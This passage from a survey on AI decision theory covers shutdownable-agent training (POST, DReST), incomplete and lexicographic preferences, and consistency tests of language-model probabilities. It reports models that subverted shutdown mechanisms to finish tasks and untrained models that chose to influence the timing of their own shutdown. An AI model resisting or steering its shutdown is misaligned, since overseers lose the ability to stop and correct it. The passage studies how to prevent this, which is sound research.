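where *r* is the reward. Suppose people split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, and pick A+ over A 90 percent of the time. If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting rewards put A+ about 0.58 above B, and B about 0.58 above A. The model then predicts that people will pick A+ over B 64 percent of the time, though the true figure is 50. A system that maximizes this reward will *always* pick A+ over B and B over A. The people had no preference in either comparison, but the trained system has a strict one in both.

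Drago and colleagues propose to collect the missing information by allowing four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The usual practice, they note, is to discard cases in which the person doesn't state a preference. Their model infers several utilities and gives each label a score. With two utilities, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's advantage on each. The scores for the four labels, in the order above, are

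(δ₁ + δ₂)/2, −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2, α and γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β,

and a higher score makes a label more likely, by the same exponential rule that language models use to turn logits into probabilities. The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the person uses the last two labels. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model gives "incomparable" a 53 percent chance for A and B, and 55 percent for A+ and B. For two identical options, "equally good" becomes the most likely label, at 35 percent.

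The extra label makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more utilities, no model that treats conflicts as they require can have a convex loss function, so training may not find the best solution. They also assume that the designer knows how many utilities there are. Finding the smallest number that fits a given set of comparisons is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

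### Training agents to have gaps

Some researchers want to create gaps in an AI system's preferences so that it won't resist being switched off. They start from a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines. The theorem shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it has the opposite preference. Neither conclusion applies to an agent with no preference either way.

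In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between trajectories of equal length but none between those of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions make an agent act roughly like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't change the chances of shutting down at any given time.

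If an agent were indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, any small improvement to the long one would give it a reason to delay shutdown. A preferential gap between the two is supposed to persist despite such improvements.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for this purpose, called DReST, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. In one of their grids, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the default shutdown time, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. It plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

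λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most it could have collected at that length.

Dividing by *m* makes the best short trajectory and the best long one equally rewarding at first. The other factor penalizes repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long trajectory ten times in a row earns 0.59 for choosing it again and 1.69 for the best short one. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember what it chose. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect the most valuable coin.

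A fuller version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and two language models. The language models chose among four ways of completing a task, such as writing a policy memo: a better and a worse result at the default shutdown time, and a better and a worse result with extra time. *Neutrality* is 1 if the agent chooses two shutdown times equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available value that the agent obtains, given the shutdown time it chose. All the tests used grids or kinds of task not in the training data.

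| System | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The researchers define a lack of preference as choosing at random, which doesn't by itself distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference. But the language-model results include something close to a small-improvement test. In the memo example, the best short result scores 7 out of 10 and the best long one scores 10. A model that splits evenly between them isn't responding to the three-point difference, although it reliably picks 7 over 6 and 10 over 8 when the lengths are the same. A direct test would raise the 7 to an 8 and check whether the split stayed even.

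A second test let the models influence the timing of shutdown, but doing so lowered the scores. In one prompt, a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, with a 60 percent chance of early shutdown. The model could reduce that chance to 30 percent, but the scores would fall to 3 and 8. This would raise the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but make the speech worse whether shutdown came early or late, so an agent of the kind Thornley describes would decline. After training, Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.620 to 0.297, and Llama's from 0.418 to 0.227. Before training, influencing shutdown was the more likely choice on over half the prompts for both models. Afterward, it was the more likely choice on 0.6 percent of prompts for Qwen and on none for Llama.

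Unlike these prompts, the training data contained no probabilities, so the result is good evidence that the training did more than make answers random. Random answers would have moved the averages toward 0.5. But the two models didn't generalize equally well. Qwen still correctly favored influencing shutdown when doing so improved the score at every length. Llama became less likely to do so even in those cases, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid the action itself.

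An analyst can also describe the trained agents as having complete preferences over whole series of rounds. DReST gives every series a single total reward, so any two series are comparable, and an even split is the best policy for an agent without memory. The preferences appear incomplete when the analyst looks at one round at a time. The single round is probably the right unit for predicting whether a deployed model will resist shutdown, but completeness depends on what the analyst counts as an option.

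Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that its method requires little extra training, and that its reinforcement learning agents were more useful on new grids than agents trained with an ordinary reward. But the paper measures usefulness relative to the length the agent chose. In the grid with two coins, an agent that splits evenly between lengths gets a perfect usefulness score but collects 3 on average, while an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4. The researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and they plan to test ordinary usefulness separately.

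## Preferences with no absolute priorities

An agent can rank every pair of options and still have no utility function, because it may give one thing absolute priority over another. The continuity axiom excludes such priorities. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be better than B, and another to be worse. This means C can't be so bad that the agent refuses every chance of it, and A can't be so good that the agent will take any risk of C to get it.

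### From continuity to a utility

Suppose a language-model agent maintains a company's software. It prefers an update tonight (A) to the same update on Monday (B), and prefers either to the permanent loss of the customers' records (C). Consider gambles that give A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Independence implies that the agent prefers gambles with a higher *p*, so there is a threshold below which it prefers B and above which it prefers the gamble. Continuity implies that this threshold is strictly between 0 and 1.

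Continuity also implies that an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between B and the gamble at the threshold. If the agent preferred the gamble there, we could make C slightly more likely and the gamble would still be better than B. But this would lower *p* below the threshold, where B is better. Making A slightly more likely shows in the same way that the agent can't prefer B. If the threshold is 0.999, B has a utility of 0.999 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1.

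Now suppose the developers have trained the agent never to accept any chance of losing the records. It prefers A to B when *p* is exactly 1, and B to the gamble at every lower *p*, so no value of *p* makes it indifferent between the gamble and B. Because it prefers B when *p* is 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, B's utility must be at least as high as each of these numbers, which means at least 1. But the agent prefers A, whose utility is 1, to B, so B's utility must be below 1, and no number meets both conditions.

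### Utilities in ranked order

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that most of expected utility theory still holds without continuity if each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one. The agent compares the expected values of the first utility, considers the second only if the first is tied, and so on. This ordering is *lexicographic*, because dictionaries order words letter by letter in the same way. The utilities are also *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no number of lower-ranked gains adds up to a higher-ranked one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates the theorem as saying that an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if such a list exists. Adding continuity reduces the list to a single utility.

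Hausner's theorem doesn't specify the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition, called Safety First, under which two utilities are enough. It requires one outcome to be so bad that any lottery with a chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. If continuity holds among the other, safe outcomes, and the agent isn't indifferent among them all, the bad outcome can have utilities (−1, 0) and each safe outcome (0, *u*). The expected value of the first utility is minus the probability of the bad outcome. The table applies this to the software agent.

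| Option | Chance of losing the records | Utility if the records survive | Expected pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update tonight | 0.1% | 10 | (−0.001, 9.99) |
| Update on Monday | 0 | 8 | (0, 8) |
| Update on Wednesday | 0 | 6 | (0, 6) |

The agent updates on Monday, and it would still do so if updating tonight were worth a million.

No single number can replace the pair for every lottery, even if the number need not be an expected utility. Suppose one could. For each chance of losing the records below 100 percent, there is a better lottery and a worse one with exactly that chance. Their numbers are the ends of an interval, and the intervals for different chances can't overlap. Each interval therefore contains a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as probabilities. This is impossible, because an infinite list can include every fraction but not every probability.

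An agent whose preferences are neither complete nor continuous can still have a form of ranked utilities. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* derives a result of this type from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for complete preferences and from Aumann's 1962 theorem for incomplete ones.

Planning also remains simple with an absolute priority. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, if the agent discounts the future, some policy that selects one action in each state is best from every starting point, just as with a single reward. So even the grid system could follow an absolute priority using a table that lists one move per state. If the designer instead caps the permitted risk and maximizes reward below the cap, the best policy may have to randomize or depend on where the agent starts, because a cap violates independence as well as continuity.

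### Paying a penny to avoid any risk

Philosophers have offered money pumps in support of the other three axioms, but not of continuity. Bales presents the nearest thing to one, taken from Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments*. The book's example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. In the case of the software agent, let A− be the update tonight minus a penny. The argument goes as follows:

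1. The agent prefers A to B and B to C.
2. It prefers B to every gamble between A and C.
3. It prefers A to A−, and A− to B.
4. By transitivity, it prefers A− to every gamble between A and C.

An agent that holds such a gamble will therefore pay a penny to escape it, however small the chance of losing the records. At one chance in a billion, it would spend $10 million on average for each loss it prevented. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation". It isn't a money pump, because the penny buys protection against a loss that might have happened.

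*Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that its case is only "almost a money-pump argument", because it needs the further principle that a rational agent won't make a fixed payment for an arbitrarily small change in its prospects. The book concedes that this principle may be less plausible than a ban on sure losses. One could object that the payment makes sense if the difference in value is infinite. The book replies that, in that case, an agent that will pay for any chance of some great good should pay any finite sum for the tiniest chance of it, which seems fanatical.

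Even if fanaticism is a fault, capable AI systems won't necessarily avoid it. Bales imagines a system that promotes wellbeing and assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would give up resources to avoid any chance of that outcome, yet it might be hard to swindle. If someone promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether the promise was a lie and whether the £100 would do more elsewhere. The pressure against absolute priorities probably comes more from the resources they divert from an agent's tasks than from the risk of being swindled. Training on a reward that adds task performance and risk reduction together would discourage an agent from devoting many resources to negligible risks.

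Step 3 relies on an extra premise, that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, some other option ranks between them. Bales, following Gustafsson, calls this the unidimensional continuity of preferences. It differs from the continuity axiom, but it is also a richness assumption, much like Suppes's demand for halfway acts. The grid system doesn't satisfy it, since nobody can take a penny off one of its outcomes. In a footnote, Bales responds to the objection that no finite system can have such infinitely fine-grained preferences. The reply is that the conclusion is the same either way, because the argument fails without the premise and still doesn't show a guaranteed loss with it.

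A similar objection applies to the chances. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that offering a lottery requires a physical way to produce events with the right probability, and that there may be no way to do this for extremely small probabilities. If so, the series of ever smaller risks has to end.

### Why finitely many choices can't refute continuity

If the series of choices is finite, an ordinary utility function can explain all of them. An agent that pays a penny to avoid a 0.1 percent risk to the records might value them at $11, since 0.1 percent of $11 is 1.1 cents. If the agent also pays a penny to avoid a smaller risk, a higher value for the records can explain that choice too.

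| Smallest risk the agent pays a penny to avoid | Value of the records that would explain it |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 10 cents |
| 1% | More than $1 |
| 0.1% | More than $10 |
| One in a million | More than $10,000 |
| One in a billion | More than $10 million |

The same is true of any finite set of options that an agent ranks by two utilities. Let *d* be the smallest nonzero difference between options in the expected value of the first utility, and *M* the largest difference in the expected value of the second. Multiplying the first utility by any number greater than *M*/*d* and adding the second gives a single utility that ranks all the options as the agent does. For the three update times, *d* is 0.001 and *M* is 3.99, so any multiplier above 3,990 works.

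Refusing a risk can't refute continuity, because the axiom only requires that *some* small enough chance of loss be acceptable. But if the agent updates tonight despite a one-in-a-million chance of losing the records, avoiding that loss isn't an absolute priority. The grid system and a language model can each face only finitely many choices, so their behavior never conflicts with continuity unless it also conflicts with one of the other axioms.

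This supports Bales's suggestion to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption without claiming that a money pump justifies it. But the choices don't determine the size of the multiplier, which can affect what an agent chooses in new cases. An agent with a multiplier of 4,000 and an agent with an absolute priority make the same choice among the three update times. If the risk of updating tonight fell to one in a million, the first agent would update tonight and the second would still wait.

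A language model that seems never to accept an option may still accept it occasionally. For example, if the logit for refusing is 10 higher than the logit for accepting, a model that samples at temperature 1 will accept about once in 22,000 answers.

Existing tests provide little evidence about a model's own priorities. Tak and colleagues told models to maximize their monetary gain and offered only sums of money, so a model that would refuse any chance of a person's death could still pass their continuity test. The scoring would even miss an absolute priority about money. A model that refused any chance of getting only $10 would choose a certain $20 over a gamble between $10 and $30 until the chance of $30 reached 100 percent. It would then switch, and a single switch was enough to pass.

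Qwen3 (4B) refused nearly every gamble under their fear prompt, but ordinary risk aversion would explain the refusals without an absolute priority. The gambles had at most a 70 percent chance of winning, and their expected values were at most about 15 percent above the certain sum.

A better test would state no goal and offer the model a fixed benefit that comes with a risk of serious harm, cutting the probability of harm by a factor of ten at each step. A model that refused at every step might be reacting to the mention of the harm instead of its probability. To check, the researcher could offer two options that both risk the harm, with a larger benefit for the riskier one. An agent that gave absolute priority to avoiding the harm would choose the safer option however small the difference in risk.

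### The argument that safety needs absolute priorities

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe AI system must violate continuity. They consider a robot whose user may or may not tell it to shut down. The robot should obey in both cases, and its preferences about how to do its task shouldn't depend on the instruction. A single utility function can achieve this by adding a bonus for obedience larger than anything the robot could gain at its task by disobeying.

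Enough tasks can outweigh any finite bonus for obedience. If each task is worth 10 and the bonus is 100, the robot will obey when disobeying would let it complete nine more tasks, but will disobey when it could complete eleven more. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because every way of obeying would then have infinite value, and the robot would have no reason to do its task well. Ranked utilities avoid both problems by putting obedience first and the task second.

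Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence. These models evidently didn't give the instruction absolute priority.

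The argument shows that no finite bonus is large enough for an unlimited number of tasks. If a designer can limit how much a system could gain by disobeying, a large finite bonus will produce the same choices, so "must" is too strong for such a system. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly concede that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Ranked utilities are more useful when the designer can't limit the gain from disobeying.

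Training a policy on either kind of objective doesn't guarantee that the policy will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues also warn that a system would have trouble learning the right utility from human comparisons. If the data don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the system learns to prefer whichever answer was more common. They therefore suggest building in the priority and learning only the preferences about tasks.

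### Risks that are never zero

The main objection to absolute priorities is that almost every action carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this themselves. Driving always involves some chance of killing someone, so a robot that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for coffee. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply an absolute priority under uncertainty and finds a problem with each:

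- If any nonzero risk is too much, the priority forbids nearly everything.
- If the priority applies only when the harm is certain, it almost never applies.
- If it applies above some threshold, two actions can each be permissible while doing both is forbidden. With a threshold of 1 percent, for example, two independent risks of 0.6 percent are acceptable separately but come to about 1.2 percent together.

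Ranked utilities at least lead to a sensible choice when every option is risky. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith describes a doctor choosing among three cures whose chances of a fatal reaction are 20 percent, 1 percent and one in 100 million. If death has infinite disutility, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so they tie. An agent with ranked utilities chooses the third cure. But it considers anything else only when the risks are exactly equal, which will seldom happen if it estimates them to many decimal places. Such an agent would spend nearly all its effort on reducing the risk further.

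Benavoli and colleagues reply that shutdown is easier to handle than killing, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. This helps only if the top priority concerns what the robot chooses. If the priority concerned the probability that shutdown succeeds, the robot could check its switch forever instead of fetching the coffee. A rule against *choosing* to block shutdown avoids this, provided the robot can be certain what it is choosing. Huemer considers a similar rule for people, which forbids only intended harm, and doubts that people can be certain of their own intentions.

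Smith proposes letting the agent ignore sufficiently small risks, so that it would no longer refuse every action that carries some chance of harm. Smith would judge whether a risk is small enough by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by its probability, to keep ignored risks from adding up to a serious one.

*Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) discusses a further difficulty, created by harms of intermediate size, in connection with an argument by the philosopher Larry Temkin. Suppose losing 100 records is as bad as some gamble between losing none and losing 1,000, and losing 1,000 is as bad as some gamble between losing 100 and losing 10,000. Substituting the second gamble into the first shows that losing 100 is as bad as some gamble between losing none and losing 10,000. Repeating this step enough times extends the result to any loss, however large. An agent with an absolute priority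 must therefore set a threshold somewhere, and might accept a small chance of losing 1,000 records but no chance of losing 1,001. This is less of a problem for a rule against blocking shutdown, because there are fewer intermediate cases between obeying and disobeying.

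## What accuracy theorems assume about beliefs

The theorems discussed so far derive probabilities from preferences, which is why they need a rich set of options. Accuracy theorems instead assume that an agent already has a *degree of belief*, a number from 0 to 1, in each proposition it considers. They show that if these numbers break the rules of probability, some set of numbers that obeys the rules is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used this idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. His argument doesn't need lotteries, constant acts or endlessly divisible states, but it does need degrees of belief, which a trained system may not have.

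### Accuracy under the Brier score

The Brier score is a common measure of inaccuracy. Let *v*(X) be 1 if proposition X is true and 0 if it is false, and let *b*(X) be the agent's degree of belief in X. The score is

B = Σ (*v*(X) − *b*(X))²,

where the sum covers all the propositions and a lower score is better. Suppose the bread distributor believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain, and also to degree 0.6 that it won't. These should add up to 1.

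| Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate than beliefs of 0.6 and 0.6 in either weather, so the first pair *accuracy-dominates* the second. The last row shows that obeying the rules doesn't guarantee a good score.

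We can see why by plotting each pair of beliefs as a point, with belief in rain on one axis and belief in no rain on the other. The truth is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the pairs that obey the rules of probability lie on the line between these two points. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either truth is the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.02, plus the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that truth, which is 0.50. If two beliefs add up to 1 + *d*, moving to the nearest point on the line always improves the score by *d*²/2.

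Philosophers add the premise that it is irrational to have beliefs when some alternative is certain to be more accurate. They conclude that rational degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, a view called probabilism. De Finetti proved the mathematical part of this argument for the Brier score, and in 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues extended the result to every score that is strictly proper, continuous and additive.

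### Three conditions on the score

One of the scores that *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (Pettigrew 2022) compares is the absolute-value score, which adds up the differences between belief and truth without squaring them. This score isn't strictly proper, because someone whose degrees of belief are probabilities can still expect different degrees of belief to score better. For example, someone who believes in rain to degree 0.7 would expect to score better by raising that belief to 1.

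With this score the argument fails. Whatever the distributor's two degrees of belief are, his score in rain and his score in fair weather add up to 2, so no pair of beliefs can beat another in both. With three mutually exclusive possibilities, beliefs that break the rules of probability can even beat beliefs that follow them, which is the reverse of what probabilism needs. A belief of 1/3 in each possibility scores 4/3 whichever is true, while a belief of 0 in all three scores 1, and lower is better.

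Continuity means that a tiny change in belief makes only a tiny change in the score. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss 2023) constructs a strictly proper score with a jump. The score measures accuracy, so higher is better, and it covers two possible states of the world. Every probability function scores about 0.71 or less in one of the two states. Suppose that some beliefs that violate the rules of probability score 1.2 in both states. No probability function dominates these beliefs, because none scores higher in both states. Yet every probability function's expected score, calculated from its own probabilities, is at least 1.207, which is higher than the 1.2 these beliefs score. Pruss also identifies the weakest condition that could replace continuity, which roughly excludes gaps of this kind.

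Additivity means that total inaccuracy is the sum of the inaccuracies of the separate beliefs. Pettigrew gives a reason to doubt it. One might think it more accurate to believe two true propositions equally strongly, and a sum of separate scores can't reflect this. Pettigrew announced that the theorem holds without additivity, but Nielsen, in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, found several errors in the proof.

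The proof looks for the probability function with the smallest expected advantage, calculated with its own probabilities, over the beliefs that break the rules. For the Brier score, this advantage is the squared distance between the two, so the proof finds the nearest point on the line. Pettigrew had inferred that a smallest advantage exists from the strict convexity of the function measuring it, meaning that the function always curves upward. Nielsen showed that the function need not be strictly convex and that the inference would fail even if it were. For example, a function that equals (*x* − 1)² for 0 ≤ *x* < 1 and equals 1 at *x* = 1 is strictly convex, but it has no lowest value because it gets as close to 0 as we like without reaching it.

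Pettigrew's theorem is still true. Nielsen proved it in a different way, and Pruss independently found a geometric proof. Nielsen's version also weakens the other two conditions. It requires continuity only among probability functions, and it allows a probability function to assign another the same expected accuracy as itself, as long as it assigns a lower expected accuracy to everything that isn't a probability function.

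### Infinite sets of propositions and imprecise beliefs

Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states, but the accuracy argument works with two and is harder to make when there are infinitely many propositions. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, proves half of the result for a large class of scores when the propositions form an infinite list. For any beliefs that break the rules, some beliefs that obey them are never less accurate and sometimes more accurate. But beliefs that obey the rules may now have such an alternative too.

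Kelley's example concerns an unknown whole number and the propositions "the number is at least N", for N = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose someone believes each proposition to degree 1/√(N + 1), which breaks no rule of probability. If the number is 5, the propositions for N = 6, 7, 8 and so on are false, and they add 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + … to the Brier score. This sum is infinite, as it would be for any other number. Someone who is certain that the number is 7 always has a finite score, because they are wrong about only finitely many propositions. Their beliefs therefore dominate the first person's, even though their certainty is unfounded and the first person's beliefs look reasonable. Kelley cites an unpublished result by Walsh that avoids the problem by weighting successive propositions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The problem doesn't arise for a trained system, which can consider only finitely many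 propositions.

The assumption of one precise number per proposition is harder to relax. An agent might put the chance of rain between 0.6 and 0.8 without favoring any number in that range, much as an agent with a preferential gap favors neither of two options. Suppose we have some method of scoring ranges, and it gives this agent an inaccuracy of *x* if it rains and *y* if it doesn't. A precise belief *b* in rain has Brier scores of (1 − *b*)² and *b*², whose square roots add up to 1. There are three possibilities:

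- If √*x* + √*y* is more than 1, some precise belief is more accurate than the range in both cases.
- If it is exactly 1, some precise belief has the same scores as the range.
- If it is less than 1, the range is more accurate in both cases than some precise belief. That precise belief can't then expect itself to score best, as strict propriety requires.

A range of probabilities can have an advantage over every precise belief only if the score isn't strictly proper. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no score consisting of a single real number can be strictly proper for imprecise beliefs. Depending on whether they favor precise beliefs or ranges, people can conclude either that ranges are pointless or that a single number doesn't measure their accuracy. The accuracy theorems can't settle which conclusion is right, because they apply only to agents whose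 beliefs are already precise.

### Whether strict propriety assumes the conclusion

Strict propriety requires that each probability function give itself the best expected score, but it sets no such requirement for beliefs that aren't probabilities. The philosopher John Norton objected that this favors probabilities from the start. Pruss develops the objection in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* by describing how someone could sensibly act on beliefs that violate the rules of probability.

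Such a person needs a substitute for expected value. For a bet with possible payoffs *y*₁ < *y*₂ < … < *y*ₘ, one substitute is

*y*₁ + (*y*₂ − *y*₁)*b*(payoff above *y*₁) + … + (*y*ₘ − *y*ₘ₋₁)*b*(payoff above *y*ₘ₋₁).

The distributor believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't, so he values a bet that pays $10 on either outcome at $6. But he values the two bets together at $10, because together they are certain to pay $10. He therefore won't buy both for $12, which would guarantee a $2 loss.

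Someone who considers these beliefs rational and accepts the reasoning behind propriety will want a score under which the distributor also expects to do best by keeping them. No probability function can dominate the beliefs under such a score, because if one did, the distributor would expect to do better by adopting it. The two sides therefore disagree about which scores are legitimate, and the theorem can't resolve the dispute. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, but not much.

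The objection has less force for a trained system, because its developer chooses the score. If training penalizes a system by the Brier score on both a proposition and its negation, believing both to degree 0.6 adds an avoidable 0.02 to the penalty each time, even if a philosopher could defend those beliefs. This pressure exists only if training scores related propositions this way.

### What next-token training scores

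Developers first train a language model to predict text. At each position, the model's penalty is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose that in some context "rain" comes next 70 percent of the time and "snow" 30 percent. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. The average loss would be 0.69 if it gave "rain" a probability of 0.5, and 0.76 if it gave 0.9.

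Log loss is strictly proper if degrees of belief are probabilities, but Pettigrew points out that it isn't strictly proper for degrees of belief in general, since someone who believed every possibility to degree 1 would have no loss. This can't happen in a language model, because softmax makes its probabilities add up to 1.

Training on text therefore rewards something close to what the theorems require, but it rewards probabilities for strings of text rather than for propositions. If most writers repeat a myth, a model lowers its loss by predicting the myth. Log loss also scores each prediction separately. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" after "Will it rain tomorrow?" can't add up to more than 1, but the loss doesn't compare them with the probabilities for the same answers after "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" A model may still learn to connect the two questions because doing so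 helps it predict text.

Language models' predictions can differ from those of a consistent agent, even for simple sequences. An agent that updates by the rules of probability expects its later forecasts to equal its present one on average, which is called the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that an earlier study found violations of this property when language models predicted artificial data.

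Later training may reward other things, such as answers that people like. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that this training may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. These questions don't arise for the grid system, because its table contains moves and no degrees of belief.

### Token probabilities and stated probabilities

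A researcher can measure a language model's degree of belief from the probability it gives the token "yes", or ask the model to state it as a number. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared the two methods on Qwen3.8 (27B) with its reasoning switched off. They used 160 items that each fit exactly one of three labels. In some, a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. This produced 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add up to 1. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

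| Method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs with "no" to both | Pairs with "yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, first token | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8, stated number | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |

The errors were largest for the label that means a hypothesis follows from its premise. Qwen3.8's first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label applies" and 0.42 for "the label does not apply". If an agent held exactly these beliefs, moving them to 0.345 and 0.655 would improve its Brier score by 0.11 whether or not the label applied.

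The first-token sums were usually too low and the stated sums tended to be too high, so the two methods can't both measure the same belief accurately. The stated numbers were also coarse, with five values making up 96.5 percent of the answers. Training for calibrated probabilities didn't make Jev fully consistent either. When Li and colleagues asked it about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

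### Consistency across related forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of rules on questions about future events. They took questions from prediction markets and generated others from news articles, then built sets of logically related questions for ten checks. One check requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q. Most of the forecasters answered 500 sets of questions per check, with each question in a separate query.

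Paleka and colleagues measured a violation as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a market with logarithmic payoffs. This profit also measures accuracy dominance. If a forecaster gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6, moving to about 0.45 and 0.55 improves its total logarithmic score by about 0.01 whatever happens. They used this amount as the threshold for a violation.

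OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, exceeded the threshold on 58 percent of the negation checks for market questions and 52 percent for news questions. For paraphrases of the same question, the rates were 56 and 53 percent. They were 27 and 18 percent when one event implied another, so that the second had to be at least as probable.

Forecasters that did well on the check for conditional probabilities also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between their violations and their Brier scores was 0.92 for market questions and 0.71 for news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so not every check is informative about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to remove violations of particular rules. This made the forecasts more consistent on those rules, but it did not reliably make them more consistent on other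 rules or more accurate.

The accuracy theorems guarantee only that some consistent forecasts are more accurate than an inconsistent one. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes the consistency checks for negation and paraphrase, but its answers don't help distinguish true claims from false ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes the related point that consistency is necessary for attributing degrees of belief to a model but not enough to identify them.

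Newer models do better, depending on how researchers ask. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 (31B). Gemma may therefore have something close to consistent beliefs within a conversation but not across conversations. Or it may work out its later answers from the earlier ones, which would make them consistent even if the first answer were arbitrary.

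Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update probabilities, using invented classes of protein and the results of experiments on them. The prompt gave the starting probability of each class and the chance of each result for that class. Models without reasoning soon departed from the correct probabilities, while models with reasoning calculated them almost exactly in the simpler version of the task. This is strong evidence that the models can calculate with probabilities supplied in a prompt, but weaker evidence that they have consistent probabilities of their own.

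### Stated probabilities and choices

A third method infers beliefs from what a model does. Yamin and colleagues used it to test whether a model's stated probabilities could be the real beliefs of any nearly rational agent. Under their definition, such an agent can have any utility function that depends only on its action and the true state, and its choices can be partly random, as long as it is more likely to choose better options.

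They derived two conditions that the stated probabilities must meet:

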